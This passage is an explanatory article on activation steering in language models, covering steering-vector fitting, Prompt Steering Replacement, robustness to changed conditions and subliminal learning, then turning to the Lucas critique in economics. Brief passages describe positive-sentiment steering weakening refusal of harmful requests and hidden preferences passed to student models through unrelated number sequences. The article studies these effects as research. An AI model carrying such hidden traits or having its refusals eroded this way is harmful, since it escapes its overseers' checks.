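# Do learned steering interventions keep working when a model's situation changes?

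## What is activation steering, and what counts as a change of situation?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by editing the numbers the model computes while it runs. It leaves the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, unchanged, so removing the edit restores the original model. Researchers have used such edits to make models more cheerful, less inclined to flatter the user, more willing to refuse dangerous requests, or much more likely to mention weddings. But they build each edit from particular data and then use it on other text, perhaps in another language or after an update to the model, where it may not work.

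### Inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how it processes them. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary (in Braun's example, "cat" becomes 1777). The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers that mix in information from the surrounding text. After the last layer, it turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

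An activation is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta used in much of the steering research, has 32 layers, and each of its activations has 4,096 numbers.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual account of how layers pass activations along. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector, so at any depth the activation is the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it. Later layers should therefore process a steering vector added partway through the model along with the model's own additions.

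Steering does exactly this. At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h' = h + a\,v$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector, which has as many entries as $h$ and gives the direction of the edit. The steering coefficient $a$ is a single number that scales the edit, and a negative value reverses its direction. The remaining layers then run as normal on $h'$.

Suppose a model's activations contain only two numbers, and the layers above the edit turn the second number, $s$, into the probability of choosing a cheerful next word over a gloomy one, given by $1/(1+e^{-s})$. On one prompt, $h = (1, -1)$ and the model picks the cheerful word 27% of the time. Adding the vector $v = (0.5, 2)$ with coefficient $a = 1$ changes the activation to $(1.5, 1)$ and raises the probability to 73%. On a much gloomier prompt, with $h = (1, -5)$, the same edit gives $(1.5, -3)$, and the probability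 rises from under 1% to about 5%. The vector and the coefficient are the same in both cases, but the gain falls from 46 percentage points to four.

In real models too, a fixed vector can be added in any context, but its effect on the output depends on the activation it is added to and on the computation that follows (*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, 2026). The toy edit also changed the first number from 1 to 1.5. If later layers use that number for something unrelated to mood, such as whether to answer in French, the edit interferes with that too.

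### Where the vector comes from

The steering method that takes the least computation is to subtract a model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) did this with "Love" and "Hate" at one layer. When they added the difference to the model's activations on a prompt that began "I hate you because", the continuation changed from an insult to a declaration of love. They made another vector from the word "weddings" and a blank. At the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words with this vector, compared with about 2% without it.

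A single pair of prompts can differ in all sorts of ways besides the intended one, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds. Each of their pairs repeats the same multiple-choice question and varies only the answer letter at the end. In one example that Braun gives, the question offers the model ten dollars now or a hundred after a week. One copy ends with the letter for taking the ten dollars and the other with the letter for waiting. The researcher records the activation at that letter in both copies, $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$, and averages the differences over all $n$ pairs:

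$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

The steering vector is the mean of the positive activations minus the mean of the negative ones, which is why the method is called difference-in-means. The whole computation took Panickssery and colleagues under five minutes on one graphics processor.

The toy vector $(0.5, 2)$ could have come from two such pairs, $(1, 3)$ against $(1, 1)$ and $(3, 2)$ against $(2, 0)$. The differences are $(0, 2)$ and $(1, 2)$. The second number is the same in both, but the 0.5 comes entirely from the second pair, and two pairs are too few to show whether it reflects the behaviour or an accident of wording. Adding more pairs reduces the effect of such accidents, but it doesn't remove any other systematic difference between the two sides. One formality pair in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts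 drafting a professional email with texting a friend, which changes the medium and the audience as well as the tone.

Steering success also depends heavily on which activations are recorded. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran et al., 2026) kept the form of the edit fixed and varied only the source of the activations. Averaged across three models, steering succeeded 48% of the time when the activations came from the last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour, and 20% of the time when they were averaged over the tokens of answers that displayed the behaviour.

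The alternative to subtraction is to search for a vector by its effect on the text. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, froze the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, started from a random vector, and adjusted it step by step to make a target sentence more probable. For a prompt $x$ and desired text with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, this kind of training looks for

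$$\hat{v} = \arg\max_{v} \sum_{t} \log p\left(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t};\; h + v\right)$$

that is, the vector under which the model gives each desired token the highest probability, given the tokens before it. Subramani and colleagues fitted a separate vector for every sentence, and GPT-2 then reproduced the sentences almost word for word. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for comparing steering methods, included a version with one vector per concept, trained on many responses that express the concept and then tried on new instructions. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) applies the same idea to the tokens of correct final answers.

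Likelihood-trained vectors tend to do better on such benchmarks than difference-in-means vectors. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compares the two on AxBench, which scores from 0 to 2. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, with an edit at a single layer, difference-in-means scored 0.32 and likelihood training 0.63. The paper's own method, Prompt Steering Replacement, instead trains the edit to reproduce the changes that a prompt makes to activations. But a higher score on prompts like the fitting data doesn't show which vector would work better in a new situation, because likelihood training can use anything that makes the chosen responses more probable, including quirks of style unrelated to the concept.

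The coefficient $a$ needs fitting too. According to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the best value differs between vectors, so people usually try a range of values and sample hundreds of steered responses for each vector. Bao, Li and colleagues instead train $a$ and the vector $v$ together. Either way, the edit's direction and strength both come from the fitting data.

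### What can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or conditions used to fit an intervention and those present when it is used. Each set of conditions is called an environment. Environments often differ in their system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places before the user's conversation.

| Change | During fitting | In use | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
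| New topic or format | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions on other subjects | Inputs |
| Different system prompt | No system prompt | An instruction to act as a blunt financial adviser | Inputs |
| Longer conversation | One short question | A question after thirty exchanges | Inputs |
| New task or language | Chat in English | Chat in Korean, or computer code | Inputs |
| Stronger edit | $a = 1$ | $a = 4$ | The edit |
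| Retrained weights | The model before an update | The model after it | The model |

When only the inputs change, the weights, the steering vector and its coefficient stay the same. If steering then fails, it is because the same edit has a different effect on the activations the new text produces.

The changes within this group also differ. A new topic changes the question itself, while a new system prompt may change only the text around it. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) treats the second case as generalising over prompts, as distinct from inputs. The surrounding text can also work against the edit. Panickssery and colleagues combined their vectors with system prompts that told the model to show the target behaviour, and with others that told it to do the opposite. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested steering with role-play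 instructions, reworded templates, translation, and text encoded in Base64, which turns ordinary writing into a string of letters and digits.

Long conversations are less studied. Bao and colleagues tested contexts of around 1,000 tokens, only a page or two. Every token that a steered model writes becomes input for the next one, so any oddity early in a long conversation can lead to more oddities later.

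Increasing the strength of an edit changes neither the text nor the weights. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives how next-token probabilities change as the coefficient grows, including a range where tokens unrelated to the target become less likely while the target's own tokens are still becoming more likely. In practice, the output can change abruptly as strength increases. Subramani and colleagues tried to turn the sentence "the taste is excellent!" negative. Strengths of 0.5 and 1.0 had no effect, at 1.5 the model got stuck repeating "bitter taste", and at 2.0 it succeeded with "the taste is unpleasant." Testing only 1.0 and 2.0 would have missed the failure at 1.5.

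Retraining is the most drastic change on the list. New weights change both the activations at the edited layer and how later layers use them, so a direction that once corresponded to refusal may now correspond to something else, or to little at all. How much this happens presumably depends on how much the training changed the model. Panickssery and colleagues studied a fairly similar pair of models. They computed vectors on the base version of Llama 2 7B and tested how they transferred to the chat version, which is the same model after further training.

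Testers must also decide what can be adjusted during steering. Ding and colleagues choose the coefficient $a$ once, on held-out data, and keep it for every test because, they argue, nobody in practice will recalibrate for each new prompt template. This seems right for testing whether an edit survives a shift. Retuning $a$ in every environment shows only that some edit along $v$ would work there, which is a weaker result and makes steering look better than it would with a fixed coefficient.

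### What counts as working

Steering can succeed or fail separately at producing the intended behaviour, keeping the text coherent, and leaving the model's other behaviour unchanged.

AxBench has a language model grade each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expresses the concept, how fluent it is, and how well it relates to the user's instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which gives low grades more weight than an ordinary average does. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives an overall score of zero, so a fluent paragraph about weddings scores zero if the user asked about tax law.

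Staying relevant to the instruction is only a small part of leaving other behaviour unchanged. Panickssery and colleagues also gave their steered models ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, and found little change. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares steered and unsteered models more broadly, on knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and the refusal of harmful requests.

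Side effects of this kind are to be expected because steering directions overlap. *VIAS* (2026) notes that different values can produce similar steering vectors, and pushing a model along one of two nearly parallel vectors also pushes it along the other. Braun recounts a case in which steering a model towards positive sentiment made it less likely to refuse harmful requests, which a test of sentiment alone would have missed.

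A change in conditions can also affect the three outcomes differently. Yang and colleagues fitted edits in English and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They report that the target behaviour often persisted while relevance and fluency got worse.

Steering might keep working in new situations because models seem to represent at least some properties, such as sentiment, as roughly the same direction whatever the text is about. Braun calls this universality. Where it holds, a vector found in one setting also works in others, and only its strength needs to be chosen carefully. But subtraction and likelihood training both produce a vector whether or not such a direction exists, and that vector can still work on familiar data. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a trained vector that worked on new inputs of the kind used in training but failed on perturbed ones.

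## How is steering fitted by imitating prompts?

Prompting a model for a behaviour usually works better than editing its activations. On AxBench with Gemma-2-9B, prompt steering (adding instructions or examples to the prompt) scored 1.075 out of 2, far higher than the vectors from the last section. But a prompt doesn't change the weights either, so it affects the response only through the activations. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore treat prompting as a complicated kind of activation steering and train a much simpler edit, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), to imitate it.

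A prompt stays in the context, and the model recomputes its effect for every new question. A PSR edit is a fixed rule fitted to the prompt's effect on one set of responses. In a new situation, the prompt's effect may change in ways the rule doesn't reproduce.

### What a prompt does to the activations

Bao and colleagues give a typical AxBench example. The user's question $x$ is how to make a cake, and the steering prompt is an instruction to refer to programming constructs, relevant or not. Putting this instruction before the question gives $x'$. The model answers $x'$ with a response $y'$, perhaps a recipe that describes adding the eggs as a loop.

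To isolate what the instruction did, Heyman and Vandeputte run the model over the same response twice, once after $x'$ and once after $x$. At response token $i$ and a given layer, the prompt's effect is the difference between the two activations:

$$\Delta_i = A_i(x', y') - A_i(x, y')$$

Both runs contain the same response, word for word, so the difference between them comes from the instruction. If we instead compared $y'$ with the answer the model would have given to $x$ alone, the difference would also reflect the different wording.

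By the tenth line of the recipe, the response already contains programming references, and the model sees them in both runs. $\Delta_i$ therefore leaves out the part of the prompt's influence that now comes through the response itself. An edit trained on these differences is also trained on text that already shows the behaviour, but in use it has to start the behaviour from a plain question.

The difference at layer $l$ accumulates the prompt's effects in layers 1 to $l$. Heyman and Vandeputte also define a local effect, which is what a single layer adds from the prompt. They compute it by giving the layer prompted activations from below but replacing the instruction's own activations with unprompted ones. In the models they examined, layers that take in a lot from the prompt alternate with layers that take in almost nothing beyond the first few question tokens. For eight of nine combinations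 of model and trait, the layer that earlier researchers had found best for steering by trial and error was either the last layer with a strong local effect or the one just after it.

### One direction, with a varying strength

All this would reduce to the ordinary additive edit if we assumed that the prompt pushes every token's activation along a single direction $z$, so that $\Delta_i = c_i z$ for some number $c_i$, and that the push has the same size at every token.

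The second assumption is wrong. When Heyman and Vandeputte prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, meaning to flatter and agree with the user, the effect was strong on some tokens and close to zero on others. It was strongest at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could turn towards or away from flattery. They instead make the weaker assumption that the size of the push at a token is a function of that token's activation before steering.

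The arithmetic of attention, the step in which a token takes in information from earlier tokens, shows why this is reasonable. An attention head, one of many units that do this in parallel, computes a query $q$ from the current token's activation, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ from each earlier token. Its output is a weighted average of the values:

$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}, \qquad a_j = \exp\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

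where $d$ is the length of the query. Now add a single prompt token $p$. A line of algebra gives the new output:

$$o' = o + \pi\,(v_p - o), \qquad \pi = \frac{a_p}{a_p + \sum_j a_j}$$

The size of the change depends on $\pi$, the share of attention that the prompt token receives. This share depends on the query, and therefore on the current activation. So far, this dependence supports the new assumption.

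But $\pi$ also depends on everything else in the context. If the prompt token has weight 1 and the other tokens have a total weight of 4, its share is 20%. If a longer conversation brings that total to 40, the share drops to about 2%. An edit computed only from the current activation has no direct access to this total, so it might keep steering the model after the real prompt's influence would have faded. That could be useful in practice, but the edit would no longer be imitating the prompt.

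The formula also shows when the single-direction assumption could fail. With several prompt tokens, the change is a sum of terms $\pi_p (v_p - o)$, and different response tokens can attend to different parts of the prompt. The terms may point roughly the same way when the whole prompt carries one message, but this is less likely when the prompt has several separate requirements.

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) examine when editing an existing token's activation can reproduce the effect of adding a prompt token in a single attention head. They prove that an exact match exists for any one query if some change to the edited token alters how much attention it receives without altering its value. The same edit also works for every query that differs from the original only in directions at right angles to two particular ones. If queries have 128 dimensions, they can vary in at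 least 126 of them. For queries outside this set, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from it.

Longer prompts are harder to match because each extra token can add another direction in which the query must not move, and a long enough prompt may leave it no direction to move in. When Zhu and Zhu measured the errors in real attention computations, the errors grew as the query moved farther and generally as the prompt got longer. The proofs hold the rest of the context fixed and treat one layer at a time, so they don't establish that any edit can match a prompt through a whole model. They do give a reason to expect that an edit that copies a prompt well on familiar text will copy it less well on text that produces different queries.

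### The PSR rule

Putting the single direction and the variable strength together gives the PSR edit:

$$A' = A + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(A \cdot w + b)\,z$$

The function ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Training fits the direction $z$, a second vector $w$ and a number $b$. $A \cdot w$ measures how far the activation points along $w$, and $b$ sets the threshold at which the edit switches on. For activations with 4,096 numbers, training fits 8,193 numbers per layer, about twice as many as for an ordinary steering vector. The number $\alpha$ scales the whole edit, and the user can adjust it later.

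In the two-number model from the last section, the second number determines how likely a cheerful word is. Let $z = (0.5, 2)$, $w = (0.5, 0)$, $b = -0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$. At a token with activation $(3, -1)$, the strength is $0.5 \times 3 - 0.5 = 1$, so the activation becomes $(3.5, 1)$ and the chance of a cheerful word rises from 27% to 73%. At a token with activation $(1, -1)$, the strength is zero, so the activation stays the same.

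Suppose a high first number marked the start of a sentence in the fitting data, and the start of a sentence is a good place to change the mood. If the first number is only 1 at sentence starts in another text format, the edit never switches on there, even though $z$ would have worked. A constant edit can't fail this way. PSR gains precision by adding a second fitted relationship, between activations and strength, but that relationship can also stop holding when the text changes.

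Heyman and Vandeputte built two versions. S-PSR edits a single layer, so it can fully replace the prompt only if later layers would have taken no further information from the prompt. A-PSR edits every layer, using a separate $z$, $w$ and $b$ for each, and passes the edited activations to the next layer.

### Training on successful responses

The most direct way to train the edit is activation matching. The model processes $y'$ after the plain question with the edit switched on, and training adjusts the edit to bring the activations close to those the real prompt produces. For an edit at layer $l$, this means minimising the squared differences at that layer and all later ones:

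$$\sum_{m \ge l} \sum_i \left\lVert A^{\text{edit}}_{m,i} - A^{\text{prompt}}_{m,i} \right\rVert^2$$

Including the later layers discourages an edit that looks right at its own layer but disturbs the computation in later ones. A-PSR sums over all layers and trains all its edits together.

The alternative is to apply the likelihood objective from the last section to $y'$, without constraining the intermediate activations. In both cases, an optional penalty stops the strength from settling at zero for every token, although Heyman and Vandeputte turned it off for AxBench because it lowered scores there.

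To generate the training responses, Heyman and Vandeputte used an existing pipeline that supplied 20 training questions and five trait-eliciting instructions for each personality trait, which makes 100 prompted questions. The model answered each one ten times. A language model then scored the 1,000 responses for coherence and for how strongly they showed the trait, and Heyman and Vandeputte dropped any that scored below 0.5 out of 1 on either measure. During training they set $\alpha$ to the trait score, so that responses showing the trait less strongly were used to train weaker steering.

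PSR can outperform the prompt it copies because this filter leaves only the prompt's successes in the training data. But if the prompt tends to fail on a certain kind of question, few examples of that kind remain, and the edit's behaviour on those questions is mostly extrapolation.

In AxBench, by contrast, a stronger outside model wrote the responses in each concept's 72 training examples. PSR therefore learns how the prompt changes Gemma's activations on text that Gemma didn't write.

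### Results against prompting

Heyman and Vandeputte compared PSR with prompting on three benchmarks. The persona test scores from 0 to 100 how strongly responses show an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating character. IFEval uses a script to check whether a response obeys a formatting instruction, such as avoiding commas. AxBench covers 500 concepts for each of its two models. The table shows results for activation matching on the persona test and AxBench, and for likelihood training on IFEval, where it usually did better.

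| Test and model | Prompting | S-PSR (one layer) | A-PSR (all layers) | Constant strength, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona, Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 66.8 | 92.5 | 95.8 |
| Persona, Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 74.7 | 96.4 | 91.3 |
| Persona, Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6 | 60.9 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
| IFEval, Phi-3-mini | 72.5 | 62.8 | 69.0 | 61.9 |
| IFEval, Gemma-2-2B | 66.8 | 54.9 | 68.7 | 36.9 |
| IFEval, Mistral-7B | 61.8 | 62.7 | 61.1 | 69.2 |
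| IFEval, Gemma-2-9B | 85.7 | 66.1 | 71.9 | 50.4 |
| AxBench, Gemma-2-2B | 0.731 | 0.367 | 0.871 | 0.783 |
| AxBench, Gemma-2-9B | 1.075 | 0.900 | 1.120 | 1.053 |

On the persona test, A-PSR beats prompting on all three models, though the margin on the two Llama models is a point or less, which is too small to mean much. To compare methods at equal coherence, Heyman and Vandeputte searched for the steering strength $\alpha$ at which each method's responses were as coherent as the prompted ones. Because they tuned the strength to the test conditions, the scores don't show how well a strength chosen in advance would have worked.

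The variable strength, PSR's main novelty, explains less of the improvement than the other changes to the method. On Llama-3.2-3B, a difference-in-means vector at one layer scored 28.9, and a constant vector trained for likelihood scored 42.9. Training the vector to match activations raised the score to 57.4, and letting the strength vary added another nine points. Editing all layers with a constant strength scored 95.8, more than A-PSR. If this pattern is typical, most of the benefit on personality traits comes from matching activations at every layer. The variable strength matters much more on IFEval, where A-PSR beat constant edits on three of the four models.

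A-PSR leads on AxBench because it expresses the concept more strongly, but its answers are less relevant to the question. With Gemma-2-2B, its concept score was 1.06 against 0.72 for prompting, while its relevance score was 1.43 against 1.76. In the cake example, its answer would say more about programming and less about cake. The relevance gap is smaller on the larger model, at 1.74 against 1.86.

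Yang and colleagues later tested both versions of PSR independently on the same two Gemma models, measuring eleven kinds of side effect. At the strength that gave it the best overall score, A-PSR raised concept expression on the 9B model by 1.30 points out of 2, but the side-effect measures worsened by an average of 12% of their range. No activation steering method expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing worse side effects on average. That average counts all eleven measures equally, but the result held on each model in more than 99.8% of a million random weightings.

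Unlike a prompt, PSR also needs training data. When Yang and colleagues trained on only 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144, A-PSR improved the 9B model's overall score by 0.91, compared with 1.06 for the prompt. A-PSR trained on the full set did better than the prompt, 1.18 to 1.03, in a separate test on English questions.

### Instructions that don't fit in one direction

PSR did worst on IFEval with Gemma-2-9B, where it followed 72% of instructions and prompting followed 86%. Part of the gap arises because five of the test's twelve kinds of formatting instruction take an argument, such as the number in "Include two sections", and a single edit for "sections" can't specify that number. With those five removed, A-PSR beat prompting on three of the four models but still trailed it on Gemma-2-9B, 78% to 85%.

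For several kinds of instruction, the activation-matching error barely fell during training, which suggests that no push along a single direction per layer comes close to what the prompt does. Training for likelihood worked better in these cases. Heyman and Vandeputte attribute this to the objective, which leaves the edit free to produce the right output in a different way than the prompt does. But the resulting edit no longer imitates the prompt, so the prompt's reliability in other situations gives little reason to trust the edit there. They suggest allowing several directions per layer as a next step. In their lay summary for the conference, they describe PSR as a method for single instructions and not yet a drop-in replacement for full system prompts.

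Different prompts for the same behaviour also produce vectors that point in different directions. Braun trained steering vectors from the same data using seven types of prompt. Their average effects were similar, but the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. A vector's direction may therefore depend a good deal on how the prompt was worded.

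### How faithful the copy is

A method can produce sycophantic text without doing what a prompt does inside the model. To check, Heyman and Vandeputte measured a relative error at each layer:

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_{\text{prompt}} - \Delta_{\text{edit}} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{prompt}} \rVert}$$

The error is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for an unedited model. For comparison, the paper also computes this error between different prompts that ask for the same trait. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, A-PSR's edit was closer to the prompt by this measure than equivalent prompts were to each other from layer 10 onwards. The paper reports similar trends for the other traits and for the two other models in the persona test.

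This result is impressive, but averaging probably explains some of it. The training data mixes five wordings of the instruction, and the edit is applied to the plain question alone, so the best it can do is approximate the average of the five. The average of a group is closer to its members than they are to one another, about a third closer for five evenly scattered points. An edit that had learned only the average effect of the five wordings would therefore already have an advantage over the yardstick. The measurement also uses responses the model wrote under the real prompt, not text the edited model wrote.

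When steering edits a single layer, the error jumps above 1 at that layer, meaning the activations are further from the prompted ones than they would be without steering. In later layers, the error falls below 1. With a constant vector added at layer 16, the pattern of strong and weak effects across tokens had started to resemble the prompt's by layer 26. Later layers seem to partly correct an edit that doesn't match the prompt's effect.

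This may be one reason crude steering works as well as it does. It also means the result depends on computations that were not fitted. Later layers corrected the disturbance on text much like the training text, but they may handle it differently in other contexts.

Different edits can closely match the activations a prompt produces. All-layer PSR and the all-layer constant method learned vectors with low cosine similarity, including at layers where both reproduced the prompt's activations well. Training can distribute an edit across layers in many ways. Two such edits can agree on every example in the fitting data and still have different effects on new text.

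### What the tests vary

Heyman and Vandeputte tested each edit on questions that weren't used to train it, and covered seven models, three traits, 26 kinds of instruction and 500 concepts per AxBench model. They fitted a new edit for each behaviour and each model. Within a test, the evaluation questions came from the same source as the training questions, and the model's weights didn't change. The paper and its appendices include no test with a long conversation, a conflicting system prompt or an updated model. Their lay summary mentions that malicious users can hijack prompts and that models can forget them in long conversations, but they didn't test whether PSR does any better.

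The experiment closest to a changed situation combined steering with prompting on IFEval. The edits were fitted on questions without the formatting instruction, then used on questions that included it. Accuracy rose from 73% with the prompt alone to 90% with S-PSR added on Phi-3-mini, and from 86% to 93% on Gemma-2-9B. So the edits still work after at least this change to the prompt. This is an easy test, though, because the added instruction and the edit are meant to produce the same behavior.

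Yang and colleagues' cross-language test was harder, and they fixed the steering strength in advance. A-PSR, the all-layer version, kept 92% of its English improvement on the 2B model and 96% on the 9B model. Prompting kept 100% and 95%, and S-PSR kept 82% and 93%. Under this one kind of shift, A-PSR kept nearly as much of its improvement as the prompting it imitates.

### Which prompts one vector can replace

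Stronger evidence on when a prompt reduces to a single vector comes from research on subliminal learning. In this research, a "teacher" model with a system prompt saying that it loves cats writes sequences of numbers. A "student" copy of the same model, fine-tuned on those numbers, then names cats as its favourite animal more often, although the numbers contain no reference to animals. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of such answers rose from 2% to 68%.

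*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces most of this effect to one difference-in-means vector, the mean activation under the cat prompt minus the mean under a neutral one, taken at the marker that opens the model's reply. When they replaced the prompt with this vector, the numbers the model generated still passed the preference on to students. The preference almost disappeared from the students when they kept the prompt but removed the vector from the model's activations.

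The general process is called steering vector distillation. A student model trained on a steered model's outputs learns to act as if the same vector were being added to its own activations. This happened even with random vectors, which gave the student a new internal direction but no recognisable trait. PSR also distils a prompt, but it stores the result in a removable edit, whereas fine-tuning the student writes it into the weights.

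The vector captures only part of the prompt's effect. Blank and colleagues measured how well the model predicted the teacher's number sequences with the cat prompt, with the vector, and with neither. Adding the vector at that one marker closed about 32% of the gap between no prompt and the cat prompt, which is a lot for a single direction at a single position.

When Blank and colleagues repeated the procedure for 16 animals, the vectors for some prompts didn't work. On Qwen2.5-7B, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never made the model name the animal as its favourite, and students didn't pick up those preferences either. Across all 16 animals, the better the vector steered the model, the more of the preference the students acquired (a correlation of 0.75). The peacock vector worked, and students picked up the preference after ten rounds of training, though not after two.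 Blank and colleagues suggest that the model represents some of these traits too weakly for the average difference to be meaningful.

In two other models, Blank and colleagues found that strong enough steering made the model name the animal in answer to every question, including one about its least favourite animal. They therefore counted a vector as successful only at strengths where this happened less than 10% of the time.

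The failures apply to constant vectors obtained by subtraction. Nobody has tried PSR on the raccoon prompt, and an edit at every layer with varying strength might succeed where a constant one didn't. But the raccoon and cat prompts are very similar, and a single vector could replace only the cat prompt. Whether a prompt reduces to one direction therefore needs to be checked for each prompt and each model, even when a similar prompt has already passed.

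## Why do relationships fitted under one economic policy fail under another?

Economists fitted relationships under one set of conditions and relied on them under another long before anyone fitted an edit to a language model. For example, they estimated how household spending varied with income and used the estimate to predict the effect of a tax cut. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that such predictions can be badly wrong even if the relationship fits the past perfectly. People decide how much to spend, invest or charge partly based on what they expect to happen, and a new policy changes what they should expect. Their behaviour then changes, and the fitted relationship changes with it. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

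The argument grew out of a dispute about inflation. In historical data, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern economists call the Phillips curve. The large statistical models of the time implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Theorists such as Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps disagreed, because they thought workers and firms would come to expect the higher inflation and adjust to it. Lucas agreed with them and set out to explain where the models went wrong.

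### The fitted economy

Lucas wrote the standard approach as one equation:

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, e_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the state of the economy in period $t$, such as output, prices and employment, $x_t$ contains outside influences, including those the government controls, and $e_t$ is a random shock. The economist chooses the form of $F$ in advance and estimates the parameters $\theta$ from past data. To compare two policies, the economist runs the equation forward with a different future sequence of $x$ for each and compares the results.

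This comparison only makes sense if $\theta$ stays the same under both policies. But $\theta$ summarises people's decision rules, which depend on what they expect. One of its entries might be the share of extra income that households spend. A household that receives an extra 1,000 dollars will probably spend more of it if it expects the same amount every year. An economist can't derive a sensible spending rule without assuming something about what the household expects. Holding $\theta$ fixed while changing the policy therefore assumes that people's expectations don't respond to the change.

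More data doesn't solve this, because a new policy changes the true $\theta$. An economist who knew the old $\theta$ exactly would still be wrong under the new policy, and Lucas was explicit that the problem isn't error in estimating $\theta$.

### Why good forecasts don't help

The standard framework holds $F$ and $\theta$ fixed, so a model that makes accurate short-term forecasts will also simulate policies reliably.

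Lucas pointed out that forecasters didn't behave as if $\theta$ were fixed. They mostly ignored data from before 1947, although more data should sharpen the estimate of a fixed number. They refitted their equations often. When recent predictions had been too high, they lowered the equation's intercept by the average error, which made their forecasts better than those from the published version of the model.

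These habits make sense if the parameters drift. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had recently proposed a model in which they do:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \xi_{t+1}$$

where $\xi$ is a fresh random change each period. Suppose a coefficient moves by about 0.02 in a typical quarter. A forecaster who keeps re-estimating it will have a good idea of its value next quarter. After 100 quarters, though, the typical accumulated change is $0.02 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.2$, and it keeps growing without limit. So a model can have an excellent record one quarter ahead and tell us almost nothing about the long run.

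Lucas suspected that part of this drift came from people adapting to changes in policy, though he accepted that some of it had other causes, such as new technology. Treating the drift as random does little harm when forecasting the next quarter, but a policy simulation predicts the effects of a deliberate change, which may move $\theta$ a long way in a particular direction. Even short-horizon simulations have this problem, because some policies change behaviour at once. Lucas gave the example of an income tax surcharge that the government announces as temporary.

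### The consumption example

The clearest case uses Friedman's theory of household spending. Friedman split income into a permanent part, roughly what a household expects to earn on average over the long run, and a transitory part, such as a one-off bonus or a bad month. Households base their spending on the permanent part:

$$c = k\,y_p + u, \qquad y = y_p + v$$

Here $c$ is consumption, $y$ is measured income, $y_p$ is permanent income, $v$ is transitory income, $u$ is random variation in spending, and $k$ is the share of permanent income that households spend. The quantities $y_p$, $u$ and $v$ are independent of one another.

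An economist observes only $c$ and $y$, and fits a straight line relating them. The slope of that line is the covariance of consumption and income divided by the variance of income. Because $u$ and $v$ are unrelated to everything else, the covariance reduces to $k\,\mathrm{Var}(y_p)$, while the variance of income is the sum of its two parts:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c, y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = \frac{k\,\mathrm{Var}(y_p)}{\mathrm{Var}(y_p) + \mathrm{Var}(v)}$$

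Suppose households spend 90% of permanent income, so $k = 0.9$, and the variances of permanent and transitory income are 4 and 1. The slope is then $0.9 \times 4/5 = 0.72$. No other straight line predicts a household's spending from its income better, on average, in this economy.

Now the government introduces irregular payments and charges that average out to zero but raise the variance of transitory income to 4. Households still spend 90% of their permanent income, but measured income has become a worse guide to it, so the slope falls to $0.9 \times 4/8 = 0.45$.

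In this example, the slope of 0.72 is a reduced-form relationship, meaning it is fitted to observed quantities without separating the mechanisms that produce it. The slope depends on both the households' rule and the variability of their incomes. The rule $c = k\,y_p + u$ is a structural relationship, meaning it describes a mechanism that stays the same when other parts of the system, here the income process, change.

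The fitted slope can also give a wrong prediction of a policy's effect even when the variances stay the same. If the government gives everyone a permanent raise of 100 dollars, spending rises by 90 dollars, but the fitted line predicts 72. If it instead makes a single payment of 100 dollars that everyone knows won't recur, permanent income and spending barely change, but the line still predicts a rise of 72.

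A more complicated equation doesn't escape this. Suppose households can't see which part of their income is permanent and have to estimate it from their income history. John Muth worked out a case in which the best estimate is a weighted average of past incomes with steadily shrinking weights, and Lucas used it to derive an equation that contains only observable quantities:

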